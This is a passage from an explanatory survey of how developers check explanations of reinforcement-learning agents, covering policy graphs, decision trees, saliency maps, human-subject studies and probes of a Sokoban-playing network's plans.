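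To measure accuracy, they used worlds with 15 items and calculated which items really mattered in each state. Given 10 per cent of the non-final states, the algorithm correctly classified items as important or unimportant more than 93 per cent of the time, and given 80 per cent, it did so 98.7 per cent of the time. But a developer may need the whole list for a state to be right. If errors were independent, all 15 items would be correct about 82 per cent of the time at the higher accuracy and only about a third of the time at the lower one. Errors probably cluster, so the real figures may be better.

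The graphs also predicted the agent's future actions. The predictions were consistently correct in worlds without chance, but in worlds with chance they became steadily less accurate for actions further in the future. An arrow's probability is an average over all the states in a group, and the errors add up when a prediction chains several arrows.

The method also needs features with only two values, as Milani and colleagues note in their survey. PrereqWorld has these by design. In other environments, a developer has to convert speeds or positions into yes-or-no features, and a poorly chosen cut-off could hide the distinction the agent uses.

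### Decisions large enough to explain

PrereqWorld's actions are things a person might plan to do, such as making a part, while the actions in most Atari games are joystick movements. *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Pocius, Neal and Fern, 2019) argues that this makes Atari a poor choice for research on explanations. The time steps are so short that a single decision usually has little effect on the outcome, and the games have no built-in higher-level concepts for an explanation to use. Highlighting parts of the screen doesn't explain how one event leads to another much later.

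The argument also implies that a developer can't test an explanation by changing a single action if each action lasts only a fraction of a second. To test the claim that an agent moved left to escape an enemy, for example, a developer might force it to move right instead. But the agent can correct course on the next step, and the game will end the same way. The developer would have to override a series of actions, and would first have to decide where the manoeuvre began and ended.

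Pocius and colleagues built three small tasks inside the strategy game StarCraft II because they considered the full game beyond the techniques available in 2019. An earlier study had found that people evaluating StarCraft players look for decisions about producing, fighting, moving and scouting. The new tasks keep all four kinds of decision but offer far fewer actions than the full game.

In the tactical task, the agent commands five soldiers in the middle of the map and repeatedly chooses which of four enemy groups to attack. Each group has three units drawn at random from six types. If only the mix of units in a group matters, there are 56 possible groups and 56⁴, or about 9.8 million, opening positions. Yet a person can describe any of them by naming twelve units, and the agent has only four choices.

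The agent in this task keeps a separate estimate for each kind of reward, such as damage to one type of enemy. This makes it possible to explain a choice between attacks A and B by calculating, for each kind of reward i,

Qᵢ(s, A) − Qᵢ(s, B)

In the published example, the agent attacks the group at the bottom left rather than the one at the top left, mainly because it predicts more reward for damaging Marines. A developer can look for Marines in the two groups, then swap them for another unit and see whether the preference disappears. It is harder to judge whether the prediction is accurate, because the game engine decides each battle through many small events that nobody would work out by hand. The developer has to run the battle repeatedly to check.

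Explanations are harder to check in the other two tasks. In one, two agents build up economies and armies, make a decision about every five seconds of game time, and are rewarded only for winning, so explaining an early investment involves a long chain of consequences. The other task adds hidden information. Each agent picks among three army types, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third, and can use a turn to scout or to block the opponent's scouts. If an agent supposedly chose its army because of something it scouted earlier, the evidence may not be on the current screen.

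The paper is a two-page student abstract that proposes the tasks and demonstrates one form of explanation in one of them. It doesn't test whether people judge explanations more accurately in these tasks than in Atari games. The argument about time steps is convincing without such a test, but the tasks also show that an environment can have sensible actions without having short chains or visible states.

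### Tasks whose best policy fits the explanation

Even if an environment is easy to inspect, the chosen form of explanation may be unable to describe good behaviour in it. When a small decision tree fails to match an agent, the developer can't tell whether the method failed to find a good tree or no such tree exists.

Milani and colleagues recommend benchmarks devoted to one type of explanation, with shared environments and measures. In at least the simpler environments, developers should be able to express the best policy in that form. For decision trees, they suggest CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright.

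There is good evidence that CartPole is simple enough. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) compared five ways of producing decision trees for CartPole, allowing at most two questions before each action. Three averaged the full 200 points over 50 trials, and the other two scored more than 198. Since trees this small can perform so well, a new method that can't find a good tree in CartPole is itself at fault.

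However, a benchmark of this kind favours the form of explanation it was built for and provides little information about tasks where trees work badly. The survey therefore also proposes benchmarks in which explanations of any type compete on the same task, scored on qualities such as how well people can predict the agent. It recommends human evaluation for both kinds of benchmark. The policy a particular agent has learned can also differ from the best policy. Several trees may score 200 in CartPole, so a perfect score doesn't show which of them, if any, describes a given network.

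### Measuring readability without readers

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to measure how readable a policy is without human readers. They started from simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. For a policy written as a program, Kohler and colleagues separate the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole program. They estimate the first by the time a computer takes to choose an action and the second by the program's size in bytes. The two can differ a lot for a large decision tree because each decision follows only one branch, so Kohler and colleagues object to measuring a tree's readability by its number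 of nodes alone, as Topin and colleagues and others have done.

The researchers distilled trained networks from a public collection, which means they fitted simpler policies to imitate them. In the version that worked best for simple control tasks and simulated robots, the simpler policy plays, the original network supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and the simpler policy is fitted again with these examples added. The researchers used 15 variants of four kinds of imitator: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of features, and small neural networks. This produced about 40,000 policies, including some 35,000 for classic control tasks such as Mountain Car, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The Atari policies received lists of objects instead of pixels.

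The computer measures were misleading at first, because software libraries run large and small policies of the same type at almost the same speed. The researchers therefore rewrote each policy as plain Python, with every calculation spelled out in sequence. Their linear policy for Mountain Car then consists of three scores, where x is the car's position and v its velocity:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
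- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. When it is at x = −0.5 and moving left with v = −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. When it is moving right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. With a pocket calculator, a developer can work out that the car pushes the way it is already going in both cases, which is how it builds up enough speed to climb the hill.

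After the rewriting, the measures led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which had found decision trees easier to understand than models built from formulas. No type of policy offered the best combination of readability and performance on every task, and some more readable policies scored higher than less readable ones. Simple policies almost always matched the original networks on the classic control tasks, but on average they did worse than the networks on the robot tasks and Atari games.

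Time and size are reasonable measures of reading effort, but they don't account for whether the reader knows what the variables mean. The MsPacman tree, with its unnamed features, would do well on both. They also don't measure how faithfully a program imitates its network. In LunarLander, Qian and colleagues fitted a tree that agreed with one network in 78 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of its score. A set of weighted formulas agreed in 73 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of the score. A program that scores nearly twice as much as the network may be a better policy, but it describes the network poorly. Language models could replace human readers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use.

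### Does readability belong to the environment or the policy?

The environment determines whether a developer can recognise the objects, calculate the consequences and rerun a situation. It also limits how short an accurate account of good behaviour can be. Topin and colleagues demonstrate this limit with PotholeWorld, a road 50 units long with three lanes. One lane is free of potholes but gives 10 per cent fewer points per unit travelled. The other two have potholes that each deduct 5 points. The state is a single number, the agent's position, and there are only three actions. But the potholes are one to two units apart, so a policy that avoids them while using the better lanes has to encode where they are. The highest-scoring decision trees averaged 49.18 points and needed almost ten levels of questions. Another method produced trees with about one level, which averaged 45.39 points, close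 to the roughly 45 that an agent scores by never leaving the safe lane.

Within a single environment, readability also depends on how the agent was trained. In a PrereqWorld with seven items, the same researchers compared trees copied from an existing policy with trees learned directly, with a small penalty for each question. All the methods came within 0.1 points of the best possible average reward, but the copied trees had average depths of 5.7 and 6.0, while the directly learned ones averaged between 3.9 and 4.3. The difference grew as they added items. The researchers attribute this difference to needless complications in the original policies, which an accurate copy reproduces.

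A developer who wants to explain one of those original policies can't substitute the shorter tree just because it earns the same reward. The longer tree may be closer to what that agent does, and its extra questions may be part of the behaviour to be explained. If the developer can choose the agent as well as the environment, training the agent with a penalty for complexity makes the explanation easier to check.

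## How often does inspection miss a wrong explanation?

A readable environment helps with verification only if a developer who understands it will notice when an explanation is false. Nobody appears to have measured how often developers do notice. Researchers would have to collect many explanations, establish independently which are true, and count how many of the false ones developers accept. The evidence so far consists of individual cases and a few experiments, mostly with students and crowd workers. The cases come from CartPole, Breakout and Amidar, which a person can learn in minutes, so a simple environment doesn't prevent misses.

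### A missing concept in CartPole

In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, a state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and velocity. A run fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track, and succeeds if it lasts 200 steps. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) uses this task to examine an explanation method from 2017. The method's inventors had compared its explanations with ones written by human experts, and Climent and colleagues also wanted an automatic check.

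The method describes each state with predicates, which are statements that are either true or false. They started with ten:

| Predicates | True when |
|---|---|
| Pole falling left, pole falling right | The pole leans that way and is moving further that way |
| Pole stabilising left, pole stabilising right | The pole leans that way but is moving back |
| Pole standing up | The angle is between −0.0005 and 0.0005 |
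| Cart moving left, cart moving right | The cart's velocity is negative, or is zero or positive |
| Cart far left, cart far right | The position is −2 or less, or 2 or more |
| Cart near the middle | The position is between −2 and 2 |

Each trained agent played 2,000 runs while a program recorded, at every step, the predicates, the agent's action and the predicates that followed. The program built a policy graph from these records. For every combination of predicates, the graph gives the probability of each action and of each possible next combination. Ignoring values of exactly zero, there are at most 48 combinations, so a developer could read the whole graph.

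The graph supplies answers to three questions:

- What will you do in this state? The answer is the action the agent took most often there.
- When do you take this action? The answer lists the states in which the action is most probable.
- Why didn't you take this action in this state? The program looks for similar states in which the action is more likely, and the answer gives the predicates that differ.

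Anyone who knows CartPole can judge whether such answers make sense. For example, it seems reasonable that the agent didn't push left because the pole wasn't falling left. But an answer can be plausible without being faithful, so Climent and colleagues built another agent that acted on the answers. At each step, this graph policy takes the action that, according to the answers, the trained agent would take in the current state.

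In a high percentage of runs, the graph policy dropped the pole or ran off the track. Climent and colleagues suspected the trained agents had learned a concept the ten predicates couldn't express, namely a pole that leans to one side but stays stable because of the cart's motion. After they added the predicates "stuck left" and "stuck right" for a leaning pole that is neither falling nor stabilising, the new graph policy was successful.

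This improvement supports their diagnosis. As printed, though, the definitions of "falling" and "stabilising" cover every leaning pole that is moving, so "stuck" should apply only when the pole's velocity is exactly zero, which would hardly ever happen. The program presumably rounded small velocities to zero.

The original explanations were hard to fault by reading because each answer correctly reported what the agent had usually done. But the graph grouped together situations that the agent treated differently, and no single answer would reveal this error. Climent and colleagues conclude that human validation might not be enough. They didn't show the faulty answers to other people and count how many noticed, so their study documents one miss but not how often misses happen.

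### What matching success leaves open

With twelve predicates, Climent and colleagues repeated the test on 105 agents, 15 at each of seven lengths of training. They deliberately included poor agents to find out how incorrect actions affect the explanations. For every agent they compared five policies:

| Policy | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Trained agent | 78.65% |
| Graph policy | 78.16% |
| Trained agent or graph policy, chosen at random at each step | 72.95% |
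| Trained agent or random action, chosen at random at each step | 5.54% |
| Random actions only | 0.00% |

The mixtures test whether the graph's actions interfere with the agent's strategy. Random actions ruin the strategy almost completely, while the graph's actions lower its performance by less than six percentage points. Climent and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph policy fits the agent's behaviour.

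This result is good evidence that the graph describes a workable way to balance a pole, but weaker evidence that the agent balances it that way. CartPole has only two actions, and any competent policy must counter a falling pole, so two policies might perform well when mixed even if they choose actions for different reasons. Random play is also a very easy baseline to beat. A stricter comparison would have mixed each agent with a graph built from a different agent. If that mixture had done equally well, the result would have shown only that both policies were competent.

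Every policy faced the same random scenarios, but average cart movement correlated at only 0.26 between the trained agents and the graph policies. The correlation was 0.55 for the pole's velocity and rotation. Climent and colleagues conclude that the explanations roughly describe the agent's general strategy but may not account for what it does in a particular run.

The graph policies also did better than some of the agents they were supposed to explain. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graph policies succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time and the agents less than 80 per cent. One likely reason is that always taking an agent's most frequent action filters out its occasional mistakes. A developer would therefore learn little from such a graph about why the agent sometimes drops the pole.

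### Claims from saliency maps

CartPole's answers left something out. With saliency maps, the usual danger is that developers read too much into them. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the blurring method, which scores each part of the screen by

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here I is the original image, I′ is the same image with one area blurred, and u is the network's list of raw scores for the available actions. A high S doesn't show what the network identifies the area as, or what the agent is trying to do with it.

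In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that cited saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence. Some may be impossible to test. For example, one claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it isn't clear what observation could disprove that.

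Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. They tested three claims of this kind with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state an experimenter can change directly. Moving an object in Toybox produces a normal screen, unlike blurring, which produces an image that could never occur in play.

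Their first test concerned a famous claim about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often clear a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then gets behind it and quickly hits many bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the strength of the highlighting varied with the tunnel's position. Moving the ball and paddle along with the tunnel didn't restore the original pattern.

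In Amidar, where the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. This suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early. Yet the score's saliency hardly changed from normal and was only very weakly related to the loss of reward. The map had correctly highlighted the score as something that affected play, but a developer couldn't have used it to predict what would happen when the score changed.

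The last claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues had formed this hypothesis themselves after watching saliency maps in which closer enemies looked more salient. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero. Although they knew the game's rules, they had seen a pattern in the maps that neither test confirmed.

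All three explanations looked reasonable on screen, but the maps supported none of them once the game changed. This doesn't establish a miss rate of three out of three, because Atrey and colleagues picked behaviours that were unusual, interesting or popular, and studied agents from a single training method. The Breakout test also measured only the highlighting, not whether the agent still steered the ball towards the tunnel, so it undermines the evidence for the tunnel explanation more than the explanation itself.

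### How well do people use explanations?

Studies of people's reactions to explanations often ask only for their opinions. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated causal graphs explaining several agents' strategies. Their ratings averaged 4.63 for whether the graphs helped them understand the agents and 4.75 for whether they were consistent with the agents' strategies. These ratings show only that the participants believed the explanations.

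Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should also measure what people can do with an explanation. They illustrate their proposals with a small grid world where farmers grow crops, soldiers protect them and skeletons attack everyone. The agent controls one soldier, which in their example moves north to protect a villager.

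| What the participant has to work out | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Will the soldier go north or attack? | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long plans |
| The overall goal | Is it protecting the villager or only hunting skeletons? | Requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| The next sub-goal | Is it heading for the nearest bridge? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
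| A change that would alter the action | Would it attack if the villager were three tiles nearer? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

They recommend including a condition without an explanation, because people may do well by guessing. They regard grid worlds and CartPole as a necessary first step but want the field to move on to more realistic environments.

Their proposals measure whether an explanation is useful, but a useful explanation can be false. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. GPT-4 had to explain and predict the actions of an agent that followed a fixed north–south route. Given examples of the agent's past moves, it predicted the next action correctly in more than half the cases, but never identified the reason for it.

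Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tried out the goal test on 100 people. They trained four agents in Ms. Pacman to pursue different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a game state with an explanation and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each type of explanation received 400 answers:

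| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although the sentence barely helped them. Even when they were very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task confusing and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. The participants were also crowd workers who couldn't rerun the game, so a developer should do better. But for developers too, a feeling of understanding is poor evidence of accuracy.

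Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether people detect false explanations of an agent. Their environment is a grid of 20 rooms in which a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. They gave 29 people written explanations of the agents' moves, some containing invented facts, and asked them to mark anything false or illogical. They found no significant relationship between the errors people marked and the actual errors, and concluded that people can't reliably detect such errors.

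The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The estimated odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 means no ability to detect errors, but its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.26 to 10, so participants may have been very bad at detecting errors or quite good at it. The interviews are more informative. Some participants said they knew an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much as the alternative or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. In a 2023 forerunner of this study, *Understanding Your Agent*, half the explanations from one method contained invented facts or reasoning. This didn't affect participants' preferences, even though they could look at what the agent did next.

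*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) sets the correctness of its explanations in advance, at 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, and tests how well people then predict the system's decisions. This design would suit measuring how often inspection misses a wrong explanation, but the study uses a simulated time-series classifier and asks participants to predict its output, not to judge whether the explanation is wrong.

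### Reading the game's logic into the agent

A developer who knows what a sensible player would do in a game can easily assume that the agent reasons the same way. Atrey and colleagues suggest that this is why saliency maps mislead researchers. People learn a game by identifying kinds of object and working out how they affect one another. When a map highlights a ball, a paddle and a gap in the bricks, people assume that the network distinguishes the same objects and that the agent is aiming for the gap.

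In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that won over 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. Saliency maps suggested otherwise, because just before the shot the agent's output depended on little besides its own paddle, and not even on the ball. They then concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was completely predictable. This second explanation is probably closer to the truth, but it is also an interpretation of images, and they didn't test it by changing the opponent's behaviour.

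The rescue grid demonstrates this more cleanly, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' policies by hand and so knew the true strategy. The medic and the engineer either dealt with victims and rubble as soon as they found them or explored every room first. GPT-4 had to explain moves that an agent would make under either strategy, using a description of the task, with or without examples of the agent's past behaviour. It identified the strategy in 60 to 70 per cent of 20 cases when the agents were rescuing at once, and in none of 20 when they were exploring first. Each set of cases was split evenly between the two roles. GPT-4 defaulted to explaining moves as attempts to rescue people as directly as possible. With the relevant path through a decision tree fitted to the agent as well, it was right 90 per cent of the time.

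People in the Ms. Pacman study seemed to assume that the agent had an ordinary goal. Each of the four goals was correct for a quarter of the questions, but when the explanation was a sentence describing the agent's next action, participants chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times and "lose a life" 86 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer goals that make sense to a player, though they say this needs more research. Saliency maps misled people more consistently. The most popular answer was wrong for all four goals, and most people who misjudged the agent that was trying to lose a life thought it had an ordinary goal, such as eating dots.

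A second developer who also knows the game may well make the same assumption and miss the error. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports something similar among people reading the step-by-step reasoning of language models. Eighty people picked which of four earlier sentences had caused a later one, meaning that removing the earlier sentence would change what the model wrote later. They were right 29 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of them chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

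In one question, the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres while working out how far someone runs. A reader looking for the logic would probably pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. The correct answer was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The study's percentages don't transfer to an agent in an environment, because the study concerns text. But it suggests that inspectors can agree with each other because they share an expectation.

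A developer who understands a test environment well can more easily work out the consequences of an action, but can also more easily come up with a convincing reason for it. A simple environment helps them check an explanation only if they compare it with something the agent does.

### What inspection is good for

Inspection can still reveal causes that a developer would not have thought to test. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of Atari screens. The brightness of these pixels encoded the move that an expert agent would make, and the researchers trained other agents to predict that move from the screen. An agent could succeed by reading the hint and ignoring the game, and its play wouldn't show this. Because the researchers had planted the hints, they knew the right explanation. Saliency maps showed that the agents relied on the hints, and Greydanus and colleagues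 report that the maps helped non-experts notice this too.

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for exploration, as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. For example, few people would have thought to change the displayed score in Amidar if the map hadn't highlighted it.

Inspection also takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before running experiments. In a made-up example, a developer has 100 candidate explanations, 50 of them false, and inspection rules out 20 of the false ones and none of the true ones. The developer then has 20 fewer experiments to run. But 30 of the remaining 80 explanations, or 37.5 per cent, are still false, so passing inspection doesn't verify an explanation.

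Inspectors can also reject a true explanation, particularly if they can't choose what to look at. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants watched a simulated car and tried to work out what triggered a change in its behaviour. Some could search for clips in which a particular event occurred, and four of the five in this group who thought of the correct trigger confirmed it. Others saw a fixed selection of highlights, and three out of five rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general answer that was only partly right. The groups were tiny, but it is easy to see why searching would help, since a participant with a hypothesis could ask for the clips most likely to prove it wrong.

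## Which environments are hard to solve but easy to read?

Some puzzles have rules and positions that a person understands at once, but solving them requires thinking far ahead. These puzzles make it easier to meet both requirements, because an agent has to learn something substantial to solve them, while the developer only has to check the solution. Researchers have studied one such puzzle, Sokoban, in unusual detail. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 examined the internals of networks of the same design that play it.

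### Solving a level and checking a solution

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with equal numbers of boxes and target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the next square is free. The player solves the level by getting every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, for example, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out.

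Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The proof concerns boards of any size, so it doesn't show that a particular small level is difficult.

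There is more direct evidence that small levels are hard to solve. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest solutions to levels with four boxes and an 8×8 playing area. Each level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on one processor. The median solution in the main training collection is 30 moves long, and there are 4³⁰ possible sequences of 30 moves, or about a billion billion.

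Checking one of those sequences takes 30 small steps. At each step, the developer looks at the square the player is about to enter. If it is a wall, the plan fails. If it holds a box, the developer also checks that the square beyond is free. The whole board is visible and no move has a random outcome, so the same moves always lead to the same position. At the end, the developer only has to check whether the boxes are on the targets.

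Some Sokoban levels may have only solutions that are far too long to replay. If every solvable level had a reasonably short solution, Sokoban would belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems lie outside NP. A developer therefore needs levels that are hard to solve but have short solutions.

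A developer can also check only some kinds of claim by replaying the moves. Checking that a plan solves a level takes a minute. But if the explanation is that the agent avoided a push because it would have made the level unsolvable, the developer has to show that no solution would have remained after the push. That can be as hard as solving the level, unless the box would obviously be stuck. For small levels, a search program can check whether a solution would have remained.

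Even if a plan works, the agent may not have followed it. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether the agent had a plan at all.

### Reading a plan square by square

All three studies use a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a network design from 2019, with three layers of 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number per square of the board, so a developer can lay it over the puzzle. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries some of its activity over to the next move. It has no built-in model of the game's rules.

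The network trained by Taufeeque and colleagues solves 99.3 per cent of ordinary levels it hasn't seen before and 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty ones. If it has to stand still for six steps before its first move, it solves 81.3 per cent of the medium-difficulty levels. This suggests it uses the extra time to plan, but learned rules of thumb might benefit from extra time too.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out to settle the question. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They expected the network to store a plan square by square, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends only on its neighbours. They chose two facts about every square:

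- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each fact has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The correct values are easy to find by playing the episode to the end and noting what happened on each square. For instance, if the agent later pushes a box two squares to the right, both squares that the box leaves have the value "right" for the second fact.

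To read these facts, Bush and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a stated fact from a network's internal activity. For every possible value k, the probe computes a score

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. The value with the highest score is the probe's answer. A probe like this has just 160 weights, so it can hardly work out a plan by itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. As a control, they trained similar probes on the board position instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse.

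They then drew the answers as arrows on the board. The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. A developer can follow these paths using the ordinary rules of the game. In the published examples, paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some, the network replaces a blocked route with a longer one or sends a box to a different target.

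These examples are selected, so they are fairly weak evidence that the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and measured how closely the arrows matched its later moves. The match improved as the network kept computing.

### Making the agent take the long way round

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether the plan influences the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with one short route and one long route. In some, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In others, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

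The researchers edited the network's activity by adding a probe's weights to it, changing g to g + w_k. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the direction leading into the long route at its start. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 25 handmade levels of each type, which became 200 after rotation and reflection. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

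| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their effect had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route. Any edit that disrupts the short route may be enough to divert the agent, since the long route is then the only sensible alternative. The box results in the third layer are the most convincing because random weights rarely worked there.

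Two further findings are evidence that the agent uses the plan. In the published examples, the arrows switch to the long route after the edit, so the plan changed along with the moves. Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plan well.

### What probes and sparse autoencoders left open

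Taufeeque and colleagues had used the same kind of probe in 2024 on their own 1.29-million-parameter network. They looked for more facts, and they measured separately how well each probe predicted the agent's behaviour and how well it could control that behaviour. The prediction score below is an F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Control is the share of edits after which the agent did what the edit implied. In the "best case" figure, an edit counts as successful if any alternative to the original behaviour worked.

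| Fact read by the probe | Prediction (F1) | Control, average | Control, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

They added the best-case figure because the agent wouldn't follow an edit that pushed a box against a wall where it would be stuck. Even so, only the first probe gave strong control over the agent. The probe for the next box predicted well but rarely changed what the agent did. The edits therefore give little support to the explanation that the network first picks a box and then acts on that choice, though a developer who had checked only the probe's predictions might have concluded this.

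The study also tested why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Someone watching might think it was lost. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five steps of a level, and replaced each one with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more. The cycles therefore seem to give the network time to compute, and the walking itself seems to matter little.

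Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network doesn't represent whether the agent is stalling in a cycle. A probe for cycles scored only 31.0 per cent, while always answering yes would score 12.8 per cent.

They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of the first from a few features at a time. Researchers hope each feature will have a single meaning. For the agent's next move, the best features scored between 76.2 and 87.6 per cent, depending on the direction, but single channels of the original network scored between 85.1 and 91.7 per cent. The autoencoder made the next move harder to read, presumably because the original network already kept the directions in separate channels.

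Taufeeque and colleagues said they had conclusive evidence that a plan drives the agent, but they found very little evidence inside the network that the agent searches for the best plan. They couldn't find several plans stored at once or anything that might choose between them. They concluded that probes and sparse autoencoders weren't enough to work out the network's method.

### How the network builds a plan

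Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same network and inspected all 96 channels by hand:

| What the channel shows | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the agent | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
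| Nothing they could identify | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are called path channels. If a box will move right from a square, a "box right" channel is strongly active at that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan two different pushes from the same square at different times.

The study explains how these paths grow by examining the network's kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square to update it from its neighbours. Some kernels extend a path by one square in its current direction, either forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Others turn the path by passing activity to the channel for a different direction. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it. Where two directions compete for the same square,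 the stronger suppresses the other.

The same kernels let the network abandon paths that reach dead ends. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the path and weaken it until another branch can replace it. In one 20×20 level, a path growing from the target passed a junction, turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values then spread back towards the junction, and a different branch grew from there and met the path coming from the box.

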